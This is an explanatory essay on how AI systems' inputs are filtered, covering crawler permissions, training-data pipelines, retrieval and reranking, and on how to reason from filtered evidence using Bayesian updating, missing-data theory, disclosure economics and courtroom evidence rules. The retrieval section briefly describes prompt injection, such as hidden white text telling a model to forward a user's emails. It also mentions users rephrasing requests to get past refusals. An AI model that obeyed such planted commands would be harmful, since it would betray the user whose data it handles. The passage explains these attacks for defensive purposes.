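# Filtering what an AI system may read, and how it affects the system's knowledge and answers

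## Where an AI system's reading is filtered

An input filter is any step that determines which text reaches an AI system, either while developers train the system or while it answers a question. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. No such model takes in everything that people have written on a subject. Publishers block access to some pages, engineers discard others as spam, and search software ranks most of the rest too low to reach the model.

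Media researchers call this kind of selection gatekeeping. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term in 1943 in a study of how food gets from the shop to the family table. In 1950, David Manning White applied it to news by asking a newspaper's wire editor to keep every story he rejected during one week. The editor rejected nine-tenths of the copy, often because of personal taste.

### Pretraining and retrieval

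Text reaches a language model by two routes. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The training software feeds in a passage, compares the model's guess at the next word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") so that later guesses are slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of knowledge, but the model cannot go back and consult the documents themselves.

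Retrieval means fetching documents while the model works on a question, so that it can read them before it replies. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in an "answer engine" such as Perplexity. The system searches for documents likely to contain an answer, puts them into one prompt with the user's question, and instructs the model to write a reply that cites them. Developers have had only limited success in stopping the model from also drawing on what it learned in pretraining. A page can therefore affect the reply through either pretraining or retrieval, even if it was absent from the other.

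### Permission to crawl

Website publishers apply the first filter. Many use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site, to give instructions to crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Under its rules, the file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. If two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the more specific one. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page. If the file is missing, a crawler may fetch anything on the site, but if a server error prevents it from reading the file, it must treat the whole site as closed.

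Crawlers can ignore robots.txt rules, which Koster and colleagues say "are not a form of access authorization". Paywalls, logins and bot-protection services such as Cloudflare are harder to get past, and OpenAI tells site owners to check that its crawlers can pass such services as well as robots.txt. A publisher may also sell one AI company a licence to content that its rivals cannot access. Publishers restrict access to protect their copyright, earn income and limit the cost of serving robots. In the survey on IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of sites bar the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of the web supplies text for many models.

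One company may run several crawlers, and a site can treat each differently. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text that may be used for training and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, so a newspaper can keep its text out of training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits pages when a user's request calls for it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation applied the rules to all three, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google lets a site opt out of the AI-written answers in its search engine without losing its rank in the ordinary results, but opting out has no effect on training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

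On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training to every participating company. Anthropic, whose engineer Kevin Kelley wrote the draft standard, has begun building support for it. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027 and Google in early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. At Google the entry will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so publishers who want only to refuse training will block some retrieval too. The announcement follows years of disputes between publishers and crawling companies, as Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. It also follows a separate IETF effort that began nearly two years earlier. Such signals can have legal force under European Union copyright law, which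 lets rights holders reserve their works from data mining in machine-readable form. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, surveys the competing ways to make this reservation.

### From web page to training text

An extraction program has to separate the writing on a fetched page from the menus, advertisements and code. Developers choose that program partly by how much computing it needs, and *FLUX* (2026) describes a trade-off between that, how much text is kept and how clean the text is. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because a page still counts as collected even if its tables or footnotes are lost.

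Developers then filter the extracted text. *Olmo 3* (2025), an account of an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, gives unusually full counts. The laboratory started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl. It first removed spam and adult sites using a blocklist, a list of sources or words whose presence disqualifies a document. Further filters dropped pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or without English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion of those contributed text to the final training mix, about one in eighty of the original documents. The loss of information was smaller than this ratio suggests, because exact copies alone made up about 26 billion of the discarded documents.

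Several of these filters are classifiers, which are models that sort text into classes, such as harmful or harmless, by comparing a score with a threshold. If *s*(*d*) is the harmfulness score of a document *d* and *t* is the threshold the developers choose, the filter removes *d* whenever *s*(*d*) ≥ *t*. A false positive is a harmless document whose score reaches *t*. Lowering *t* removes more harmful documents but also produces more false positives. Language filters instead keep the pages that score high. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists 0.65 beside its language filter. With a threshold at that level, a page half in English and half in Welsh might well be removed.

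The Olmo team trained a quality classifier on positive examples that included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from the forum site Reddit, with ordinary web text as the negative examples. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. Simple rules can be even cruder. For academic PDFs, which the team's crawler gathered without bypassing paywalls, one rule dropped any document with more than 30% tables and another dropped any with more than 20% numbers. These rules are an easy way to remove junk, but they would also remove a good statistical annex.

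Other developers work in much the same way, and *FLUX* calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous", but developers add filters to suit their own aims. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier for sensitive content on top of a language filter for English and Chinese. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German-first model for mobile phones, uses a public blocklist of web addresses with categories that range from malware to fake news. The model's developers therefore rely on outsiders' judgement of which sites count as fake news. Privacy law and caution are other reasons to filter. The Olmo team removed 4.9% of its remaining PDFs because they exposed personal information.

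### From search index to answer

On the retrieval route, a page must first enter a search index, which records the terms that occur in each page. The search company decides which pages to include. When a question arrives, an AI system often splits it into several narrower searches, a technique that Google's *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out", and a retriever selects the pages that match best. This first pass is crude because it has to be quick. A second model, called a reranker, then compares each selected page with the question more closely and reorders the pages so that the answering model reads only the top few. The company running the service chooses how many pages to keep based on both accuracy and cost, since each extra page takes computing time.

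The final selection of pages is narrow. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries on six AI search services and on Google and Bing. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of an ordinary search. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI results. The researchers counted citations, and a service may read pages that it never cites, so 4.3 probably understates how many pages the services read. The models behind these services have also changed since 2025.

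An organisation that deploys an AI system can add a list of its own, such as an allowlist, which names the only sources the system may read. A hospital might allow only its own guidelines and a handful of journals, to improve accuracy and limit its liability. Many systems then run a classifier over the incoming pages to screen for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and for prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a page in the hope that the model will follow them. For example, a line of white text on a white background might tell the model to forward the user's emails. An article that explains prompt injection and quotes a few examples looks a lot like an attack, so the classifier can easily flag it by mistake.

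### Hard and soft, source and content, announced and silent

A hard filter removes an item entirely, so no later step can restore it. Blocklists and allowlists work this way, and so does a robots.txt refusal when the crawler honours it. A soft filter changes an item's rank or weight without removing it. The Olmo team's collection held 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and its training mix held 152 billion, so the model trained on this material more than four times over on average, while general web text made up a smaller share of the mix than of the collection. A soft filter can have the same effect as a hard one when combined with another limit. For example, if a reranker changes the order of pages and the model reads only the first ten, any page ranked lower is excluded.

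Filters also differ in whether they examine a text's source or its content. A source filter takes little computing power, can run before the text is extracted, and can't be evaded by clever wording, but it discards the good pages of a bad site. A content filter can keep those pages, but it makes errors about wording. For instance, a filter that uses a list of obscene words will also catch medical pages that contain them.

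Most input filters leave no sign that they have removed anything. One exception is the status code 451, "unavailable for legal reasons", which a web server can return to give the system evidence that a page exists and that someone has withheld it. By contrast, a reranker that selects ten pages out of fifty passes them on without mentioning the other forty, and a model has no list after pretraining of the documents that its developers excluded.

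### Filtering and refusing

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the knowledge. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and users sometimes get around the refusal by rephrasing. Rephrasing will not help if developers removed the relevant documents before pretraining, unless the model can piece the information together from other things it learned or gets it through retrieval. Users can usually tell when a model is refusing, but a model that lacks the information may give a fluent answer based on whatever it did receive.

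However, a one-sided answer does not prove that a filter removed evidence. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 19 of 21 participants complained that answer engines failed to give a balanced view. One noticed that the cited sources discussed both advantages and drawbacks, while the answer just agreed with the question. In that case, the evidence had passed every filter, and the model left it out when writing the answer.

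### An invented example

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, and 1,000 web pages are relevant to the question. Those pages are the candidate pool, which is all the documents relevant to a question before any filtering. The numbers here are invented.

| Gate | Pages that pass | Share kept at this gate |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to crawl | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
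| Search index | 560 of 700 | 80% |
| Retrieval | 50 of 560 | 9% |
| Reranker | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Safety screen | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The model reads fewer than 1% of the pages. That alone need not mislead it, since nine pages picked at random would reflect the pool fairly well on average. The selection is biased when a page's chance of passing the filter depends on what the page concludes.

Crawling permissions can favour the supplement without anyone intending it. No publisher blocks crawlers because of one article's findings, but companies that sell the supplement want every crawler to visit, while medical journals that published studies finding no effect may be behind paywalls. Suppose the pool has 500 pages in favour and 500 against, and crawlers may fetch 450 of the favourable pages but only 250 of the others. The favourable share rises from 50% to 64%. If every later filter is neutral,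 the model will end up with about six pages in favour and three against.

Filtering at the index could favour either side. If a press release appears on forty sites, removing the copies corrects a false impression of wide agreement, and a spam rule that catches the sellers' pages would also help the sceptical side. Retrieval discards far more pages than any other stage, but it doesn't skew the balance unless a page's conclusion affects whether it matches the search. That might happen if the search terms are "lowers blood pressure" and the sceptical pages contain "no significant difference" instead. A reranker that favours direct answers could put a confident sales page above a hedged review.

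The safety screen removes only one page, but suppose that page is a toxicologist's warning about liver damage, full of words like "poisoning" and "lethal dose". If none of the other nine pages mentions the risk, the model reads nothing about the fact the person asking most needed.

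## What can be inferred from evidence that has been filtered

In the supplement example, the model reads roughly six pages in favour and three against. All of them may be accurate, but how far they should change the model's opinion depends on both their content and how the filters picked them. Two readers with the same nine pages can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions if they know different things about the filters.

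### The updating rule

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, handles filtered evidence correctly as long as the reader applies it to the right event. Let *H* be a hypothesis, such as "the supplement lowers blood pressure", and let *S* be the set of documents that comes out of the filter. Then:

posterior odds of *H* = prior odds of *H* × P(filter outputs *S* | *H*) / P(filter outputs *S* | not-*H*)

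The odds of *H* are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of this output if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. The usual mistake is to consider only how probable the facts in *S* are and forget that the filter might have output something else. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes this mistake as ignoring the difference between "*U* has occurred" and "*U* is observed".

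To calculate P(filter outputs *S* | *H*), the reader considers every body of evidence *E* that might exist. For each one, the reader multiplies the probability of *E* given *H* by the probability that the filter would turn *E* into *S*, and then adds up the results:

P(filter outputs *S* | *H*) = Σ P(*E* | *H*) × P(filter outputs *S* | *E*)

The reader therefore needs a view of the filter as well as a view of the world.

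In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a biased coin. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible ways of choosing give very different probabilities.

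| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability of heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance, then gave the results | 8 to 1 | 8/9, or 0.89 |
| Always names three heads, at random, if there are at least three | 1.42 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Names every head | 1 to 16 | 1/17, or 0.06 |

Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side two-thirds of the time, and a speaker who has seen ten flips names three that came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds of a heads bias, and three heads multiply them by eight. If the speaker always names three heads when there are enough to name, the report shows only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70.1% of the time with a tails-biased one, so the report is weak evidence of a heads bias. If the speaker names every head, the other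 seven flips must have been tails, and the same report is strong evidence against a heads bias.

A reader who doesn't know how the speaker chose which flips to report has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the speaker picked three flips at random in advance or that the speaker names every head. The probability of a heads bias is then 0.51, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the announcement.

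The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, choosing at random when there are two, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the prize is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

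### When a reader can ignore the filter

Modelling the filter is a lot of work, but a reader can skip it when the evidence meets a condition called "coarsening at random", which Grünwald and Halpern (2014) examine in *Updating Probabilities*. The condition holds when the chance of getting the report is the same in every state of the world that the report leaves open. The standard Monty Hall problem doesn't meet it. When the contestant has picked door 1, the host has to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, but opens door 2 only half the time if the prize is behind door 1. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

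Statisticians have a matching theory for missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing and still always draw correct conclusions. Rubin's work led to three categories, which Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, explain using a school survey of age, gender and obesity:

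- Data are *missing completely at random* if some students lose their questionnaires by accident.
- Data are *missing at random* if older teenagers tend not to report their weight, whatever it is. The name is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on age, which the school has on record for everyone.
- Data are *missing not at random* if obese students are embarrassed and keep their weight to themselves. Here the missing value is itself the reason that it is missing.

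An input filter can fall into any of these categories. A crawler that loses pages to random server faults only shrinks the sample. A filter that depends on the type of site distorts the overall result, but a reader can correct for it. Suppose the candidate pool contains 100 journal articles, of which 20 favour the supplement, and 100 shop pages, of which 90 favour it. True support is 55%. Paywalls block 80 of the articles, regardless of their findings. The reader then sees 20 articles, 4 of them favourable, and all 100 shop pages, so support appears to be 78%. A reader who knows that the pool was half articles and half shop pages can average the two rates, 20% and 90%, to recover the true 55%.

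The repair fails if the paywalled articles differ in their findings from the free ones. The reader cannot check this from the free articles alone, and Mohan and Pearl say it is "almost impossible for a practicing statistician to decide" whether the missing-at-random condition holds in a given problem. They recommend drawing a diagram of what causes the gaps, which can show whether any method could recover the answer. A filter's developers know enough to draw this diagram, but a model that receives only the filter's output usually lacks the information to do so.

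### Correcting for known pass rates

Selecting studies without regard to their conclusions makes an estimate less precise, whereas selecting them by their conclusions biases it. Suppose 20 studies address a question, 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable, so true support is 60%. A filter that passes 45% of each kind lets through about nine. On average, 60% of those will be favourable, but a random draw of nine will have an unfavourable majority about one time in five.

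Now suppose the filter passes 90% of the favourable studies and 45% of the unfavourable ones. On average, 10.8 favourable and 3.6 unfavourable studies get through, so support appears to be 10.8/14.4, or 75%, instead of 60%. This gap is a selection effect, a difference between the evidence seen and all the evidence, caused by how the evidence was selected. Collecting more studies does not close it. With 1,200 favourable and 800 unfavourable studies, the neutral filter would give a figure very close to 60%, while the biased filter would still give 75%, and the reader would be more confident in it.

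A reader who knows the pass rates can correct the error by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 10.8/0.9 = 12 favourable studies and 3.6/0.45 = 8 unfavourable ones. The ratio of the two rates is enough to recover the favourable share. If favourable studies are twice as likely to pass, the reader halves the observed odds of 3 to 1 and gets 1.5 to 1, which is 60% again.

Scientific journals are a well-studied filter of this kind. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* says that publication bias occurs when a study's results affect its probability of reaching the literature. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, developed two ways to estimate that probability. One uses replications, which repeat an experiment with new participants. Without selective publication, the original estimate would be larger than the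 replication estimate about as often as it would be smaller, so an imbalance shows how journals selected the originals. In experimental economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. At that ratio, if only one study in ten found a significant effect, more than three-quarters of published studies would report one. For studies of how minimum wages affect employment, they estimated that significant negative results were about three times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

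The operator of an input filter could measure pass rates more directly by running a sample of documents with known conclusions through it. The usual accuracy figures for a classifier would not be enough, because they don't separate documents by their conclusions on a particular question.

Correction removes the bias on average, but it magnifies the effect of chance. If only 1% of unfavourable studies pass, each one that passes stands for 100, and the estimate changes greatly depending on whether one or two got through. If none pass, correction is impossible, because the reader sees only favourable studies whether the pool held 0, 8 or 800 unfavourable ones. Mohan and Pearl likewise require some observed cases of every kind, since otherwise the hidden cases "can be arbitrary". At best, a reader who knows how many studies are missing can calculate upper and lower bounds on the true figure.

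### Silence as bad news

Economists have a more hopeful argument, in which the reader learns from what is absent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. The salesman can conceal any piece but cannot lie about it. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

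Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and a seller can either prove the quality or stay silent. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, so buyers should lower their guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 now have a reason to prove their quality, which lowers the guess to 1.5, and then sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers correctly take silence to mean the worst quality. Economists call this unravelling.

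Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. The salesman then reports the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that nothing left out is better than the least favourable item reported. A model that reads only the top ten pages from a reranker also sees a limited selection, but it cannot safely infer that every unread page is less favourable to the supplement than the tenth, because rerankers sort pages by relevance rather than by how favourable they are.

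The argument depends on several premises, and most of them fail when an AI system reads the output of a filter.

Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the seller has information and to be able to detect when some is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumption "takes an extreme form" in his model, where the buyer can in effect verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". If a seller might have nothing to report, unravelling stops, because sellers with bad news can pass for uninformed ones. An AI model that receives nine pages and is not told how many others exist is in a worse position than the buyer, because it sees no omission from which to draw an inference.

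Drawing conclusions from missing evidence also requires knowing why it was removed. A buyer can assume that a salesman hides bad news, but input filters remove pages for many reasons, such as spam, copyright or dangerous content. The filter removed the toxicologist's warning because it contained words like "lethal dose", and it could also remove a page praising the supplement because it looked like an advertisement. Assuming that every missing page is unfavourable to the supplement would introduce a new bias.

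A buyer can infer bad news from a seller's silence only if disclosure takes little money or effort and the seller is free to respond to the buyer's suspicion. These conditions may not hold for filtered pages. Some publishers withhold pages because they want to be paid, and a search service drops pages partly because each one takes computing time. Developers set a classifier's threshold, and it does not change when the model becomes more sceptical. If the classifier removes a favourable page by mistake, whoever wrote it may never find out, and so cannot come forward as the seller of a good product would.

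The premise that the seller cannot lie fits filtering better, since filters usually remove text without rewriting it, though the pages that remain may be false.

Finally, *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) points out that the prediction requires buyers to treat undisclosed information with extreme scepticism. A reader who doesn't know that a filter exists cannot do this. They will take the 75% support in the example above at face value, and the figure will look more reliable because the pages agree with one another.

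Competition between the parties supplying evidence can sometimes make up for a reader's lack of scepticism. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that if parties with opposed interests hold the same evidence, at least one of them will want to reveal any given item. Courts rely on a similar idea when they hear two opposing sides. The filters in an AI pipeline don't compete, since each one can only remove material from what the previous one passed on.

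### Readers who do not correct

Experiments show that people infer too little from silence even when they know someone may be hiding something. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people each play 45 rounds of a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders revealed more than 90% of 4s and 5s but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s.

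In theory, receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent. They guessed about 2.2 to 2.3 on average without feedback, and 1.9 if they learned the true number after each round. The theoretical answer is a demanding standard, because some senders with a 2 or 3 also stayed silent. The comparison is fairer in a version with numbers from 1 to 10, where receivers guessed 3.42 on average after silence and the hidden numbers averaged 2.62. The senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average and profited from withholding. Feedback helped receivers most when it came immediately and after every round, but someone who gets an answer from an AI system rarely learns what the filters left out.

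Readers can also go wrong when the selected evidence looks balanced. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a reader who averages the displayed evidence without correcting for selection. In their example, one-fifth of all observations are 9s and four-fifths are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other shows only 4s. If the display includes equal numbers of each, 9s look as common as 4s, and the reader concludes that the average is 6.5.

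Cao and Sun's remedy gives each side the same number of *possible* slots and leaves a slot empty if its owner withholds the result. With large pools, the advocate for high numbers can fill only a fifth of its slots, because only a fifth of its observations are 9s. The other advocate fills four-fifths, and the average returns to 5. The remedy requires a list of studies fixed before anyone knows the results. Search services have no such list, so a service that picks five pages for a claim and five against it may recreate the original error.

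Journalism can mislead readers in a similar way without any advocate trying to do so. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) describes computer simulations in which journalists select scientific findings and members of the public update their beliefs based on that selection. Standard journalistic practices, such as favouring extreme results and giving equal coverage to both sides of a fixed neutral point, could significantly distort public belief. Existing errors in public belief could then distort the reporting further. The researchers ran the simulations with and without confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. The simulations identify ways that curation can mislead, but they don't measure how much it misleads actual newspaper readers.

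### How hard the rule is to follow

Even a reader who knows about the filter may be unable to work out what the filtered evidence implies. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, makes this objection in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). Demski imagines a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker who never lies but chooses what to say. The listener gives a nonzero probability to the speaker producing any list of statements that a computer program could generate, trusts that each statement is true, and never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one. Demski argues that no computer program can hold beliefs that meet all these conditions.

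Inference is difficult because the listener's current opinion depends on everything the speaker might say later. If the speaker never lies, the listener's probability for a statement *X* must be at least as high as the probability that the speaker will ever assert *X*. No program can work out in general what the speaker will say, even if the listener's hypotheses include a perfect model of how the speaker works.

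Demski's result concerns the most general case, and many filters are much simpler. The example with 12 and 8 studies required only two divisions, and the coin example required a short sum. Grünwald and Halpern describe more ordinary obstacles that also affect simple filters. The reader often doesn't know the probabilities of the different reports, or even what other reports were possible. The number of possible worlds also grows very quickly. For example, a disease can be present or absent in 100 people in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, before the reader even considers the filter.

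A reader who doesn't know how evidence was filtered can assume the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) treats the problem as a game in which a quizmaster chooses how to select the reports and a contestant chooses how to update on them. The contestant looks for the probabilities that do best against the most damaging selection method. This approach doesn't require the reader to guess the real method, but it may make them more cautious than necessary if the filter is harmless.

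### Dismissing unwelcome evidence

Yudkowsky warns people who know about filtering not to reject inconvenient facts just because someone selected them. He gives the example of a "clever arguer" who is paid to persuade people that a box contains a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave things out. The box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. The stamp is therefore evidence for a diamond, even though the arguer's motive gives a listener reason to wonder what the arguer left out.

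In a later comment on the post, Yudkowsky describes how the listener's probability should change. It starts at one half and rises with each point the arguer makes. It then drops sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener learns that no more points are coming. Its final value depends on whether the case was stronger or weaker than the one a clever arguer could have made for an empty box.

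Yudkowsky thinks people are most likely to misuse the idea of filtering on questions they already care about. Someone annoyed by a one-sided opposing argument probably already knows the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to imagine that more evidence in their favour is being hidden. Suspicion is more justified when someone hears only one side of an unfamiliar question. Even then, they should discount the evidence only as far as their knowledge of how it was selected justifies. Hearing the speaker who always names three heads still raises the probability of a heads bias from 0.50 to 0.59.

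## Withholding evidence to improve a reader's judgement

A reader who knows how the evidence was selected, and discounts it correctly, will not on average judge worse for seeing it. Many readers don't discount correctly, so people who control the evidence sometimes withhold true and relevant material to improve those readers' judgement. Judges keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors, and developers keep some web pages from AI systems for much the same reason.

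### Why more evidence should help

Philosophers generally hold that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Rudolf Carnap named this the requirement of total evidence in the 1940s. It covers only evidence that someone already has. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to look for more by proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

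Suppose a red urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a blue urn holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, and a player wins one point for naming it. With no information, the player's expected score is 0.5. If the player first draws a chip from the chosen urn and names the urn where that colour is more common, the expected score rises to 0.7.

Good's proof covers any decision. Let *e* be a piece of evidence that might turn up, and let EU(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of action *a* for someone who has seen *e*. Then:

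Σ P(*e*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

On the left, the person sees the evidence and then picks the best action. On the right, they commit to one action in advance, which is worth the same as deciding without the evidence. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen *e* can still take the action they would have taken without it. The two sides are equal if no possible evidence would change the decision.

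The proof assumes that examining the evidence takes no resources, which is not quite true for an AI system that uses computing time to read every page. It also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change how other people behave. Most importantly, it assumes that the reader follows the updating rule, taking account of how the evidence reached them, and then chooses the best action.

A reader who trusts a source too much breaks this last condition. Suppose the player can't see the chip but hears its colour from a reporter who is right 80% of the time, and the red urn starts with a probability of 65%. A report of "blue" should lower that probability to 53%, so the player should still name the red urn. A player who treats the report as certain lowers the probability to 44% and names the blue urn instead. This player always follows the report and is right 62% of the time. Without the report,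 they would always name the red urn and be right 65% of the time. Withholding the report would make the player more accurate, but so would telling them the reporter's error rate. The player could do far worse if someone who wanted them to fail chose which reports they heard.

Good's result is also an average, calculated from the reader's own probabilities, so a particular true fact can still mislead. Suppose the urns are equally likely again, and an onlooker who knows that the coin chose the red urn sees that the player is about to draw a blue chip. The chip will lower the player's probability for the red urn from 50% to 30%, so the player will name the wrong urn despite reasoning correctly. People who withhold evidence for a reader's benefit usually believe that, like the onlooker, they know the truth and can see that the evidence will mislead.

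### The judge who keeps evidence from jurors

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that courts are sometimes right to withhold relevant evidence from jurors, even when the only aim is a true verdict. A judge may stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's character or past crimes, because they might give this information too much weight and reach a false verdict. Goldman's argument conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that someone who controls the evidence another person receives, and cares only about the truth, should pass on everything relevant that they can easily supply.

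Withholding evidence can be a form of what philosophers call epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, so that they judge better. In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson also counts controlling the order in which people receive evidence, since order can affect their conclusions, so a soft filter could be paternalistic too.

Whether a restriction counts as epistemic paternalism depends partly on its motive, and Jackson doubts that many real cases are purely epistemic. A judge cares about jurors' beliefs largely because the court should convict the guilty and free the innocent. A hospital that limits what its AI system may read solely to avoid lawsuits is not being epistemically paternalistic, although a hospital trying to make the system more accurate would withhold the same pages.

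The argument for excluding an item needs five premises:

1. The reader would give the item the wrong weight, and this would make their judgement less accurate.
2. Explaining the item or warning about it would work less well than removing it.
3. The gatekeeper can identify such items more reliably than the reader can.
4. The reader will not fill the gap with a guess that does more harm than the item.
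5. Removing the item will not damage the reader's judgement of other questions by more than it helps with this one.

There is good evidence that people overweight some kinds of information. For example, people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, an error called hindsight bias. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* suggests that this bias partly explains a US rule that keeps jurors from hearing about safety measures a defendant took after an accident. But experiments have found hindsight bias in judges too, which makes it harder to argue that the person withholding evidence weighs it better than the reader would. A general rule avoids some of this difficulty, because its drafters don't need to know how any particular accident turned out.

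### Exclusion when the jury reasons well

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets judges exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The usual justification is that jurors make mistakes. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) gives a different justification, which applies even if everyone in court is rational.

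In Bull and Watson's model, a litigant has private knowledge and may also have a document, which the litigant can show or hold back but cannot forge. The jury can learn from the document's existence, which Bull and Watson call its face-value signal. It can also learn about the litigant from the decision to show the document.

In their example, a defendant is accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m., and a security video shows the defendant at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20 p.m. The defendant could still have reached the store by driving fast, so the video is only mild evidence of innocence. An innocent defendant might withhold it for fear that the jury will think it was staged, while a guilty one might show it, expecting the jury to be impressed. If the jury believes that only innocent defendants would show such a video, it will draw exactly the wrong conclusion. The error arises because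 the jury and the defendant have mismatched beliefs about each other, even though neither has reasoned badly.

Suppose, for illustration, that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and that 60% of innocent defendants have such a video, compared with 40% of guilty ones. The jury's error is the squared difference between the probability it assigns to innocence and the truth, which is 1 if the defendant is innocent and 0 if guilty.

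| What happens | Jury's average error |
|---|---|
| The judge excludes the video | 0.25 |
| Every defendant who has the video shows it, and the jury expects this | 0.24 |
| Only guilty defendants show it, but the jury expects only innocent ones to | 0.48 |

Admitting the video might reduce the error by 0.01 or increase it by 0.23. Bull and Watson therefore recommend that a court worried about the worst case exclude evidence that is only mildly relevant compared with what the litigant privately knows. But a video from the stadium at exactly 10:00 p.m. would help the defendant whatever the jury believed about their motives, so every defendant who had one would show it. A court can also compel litigants to hand over documents it knows exist, or admit two weak documents only as a pair.

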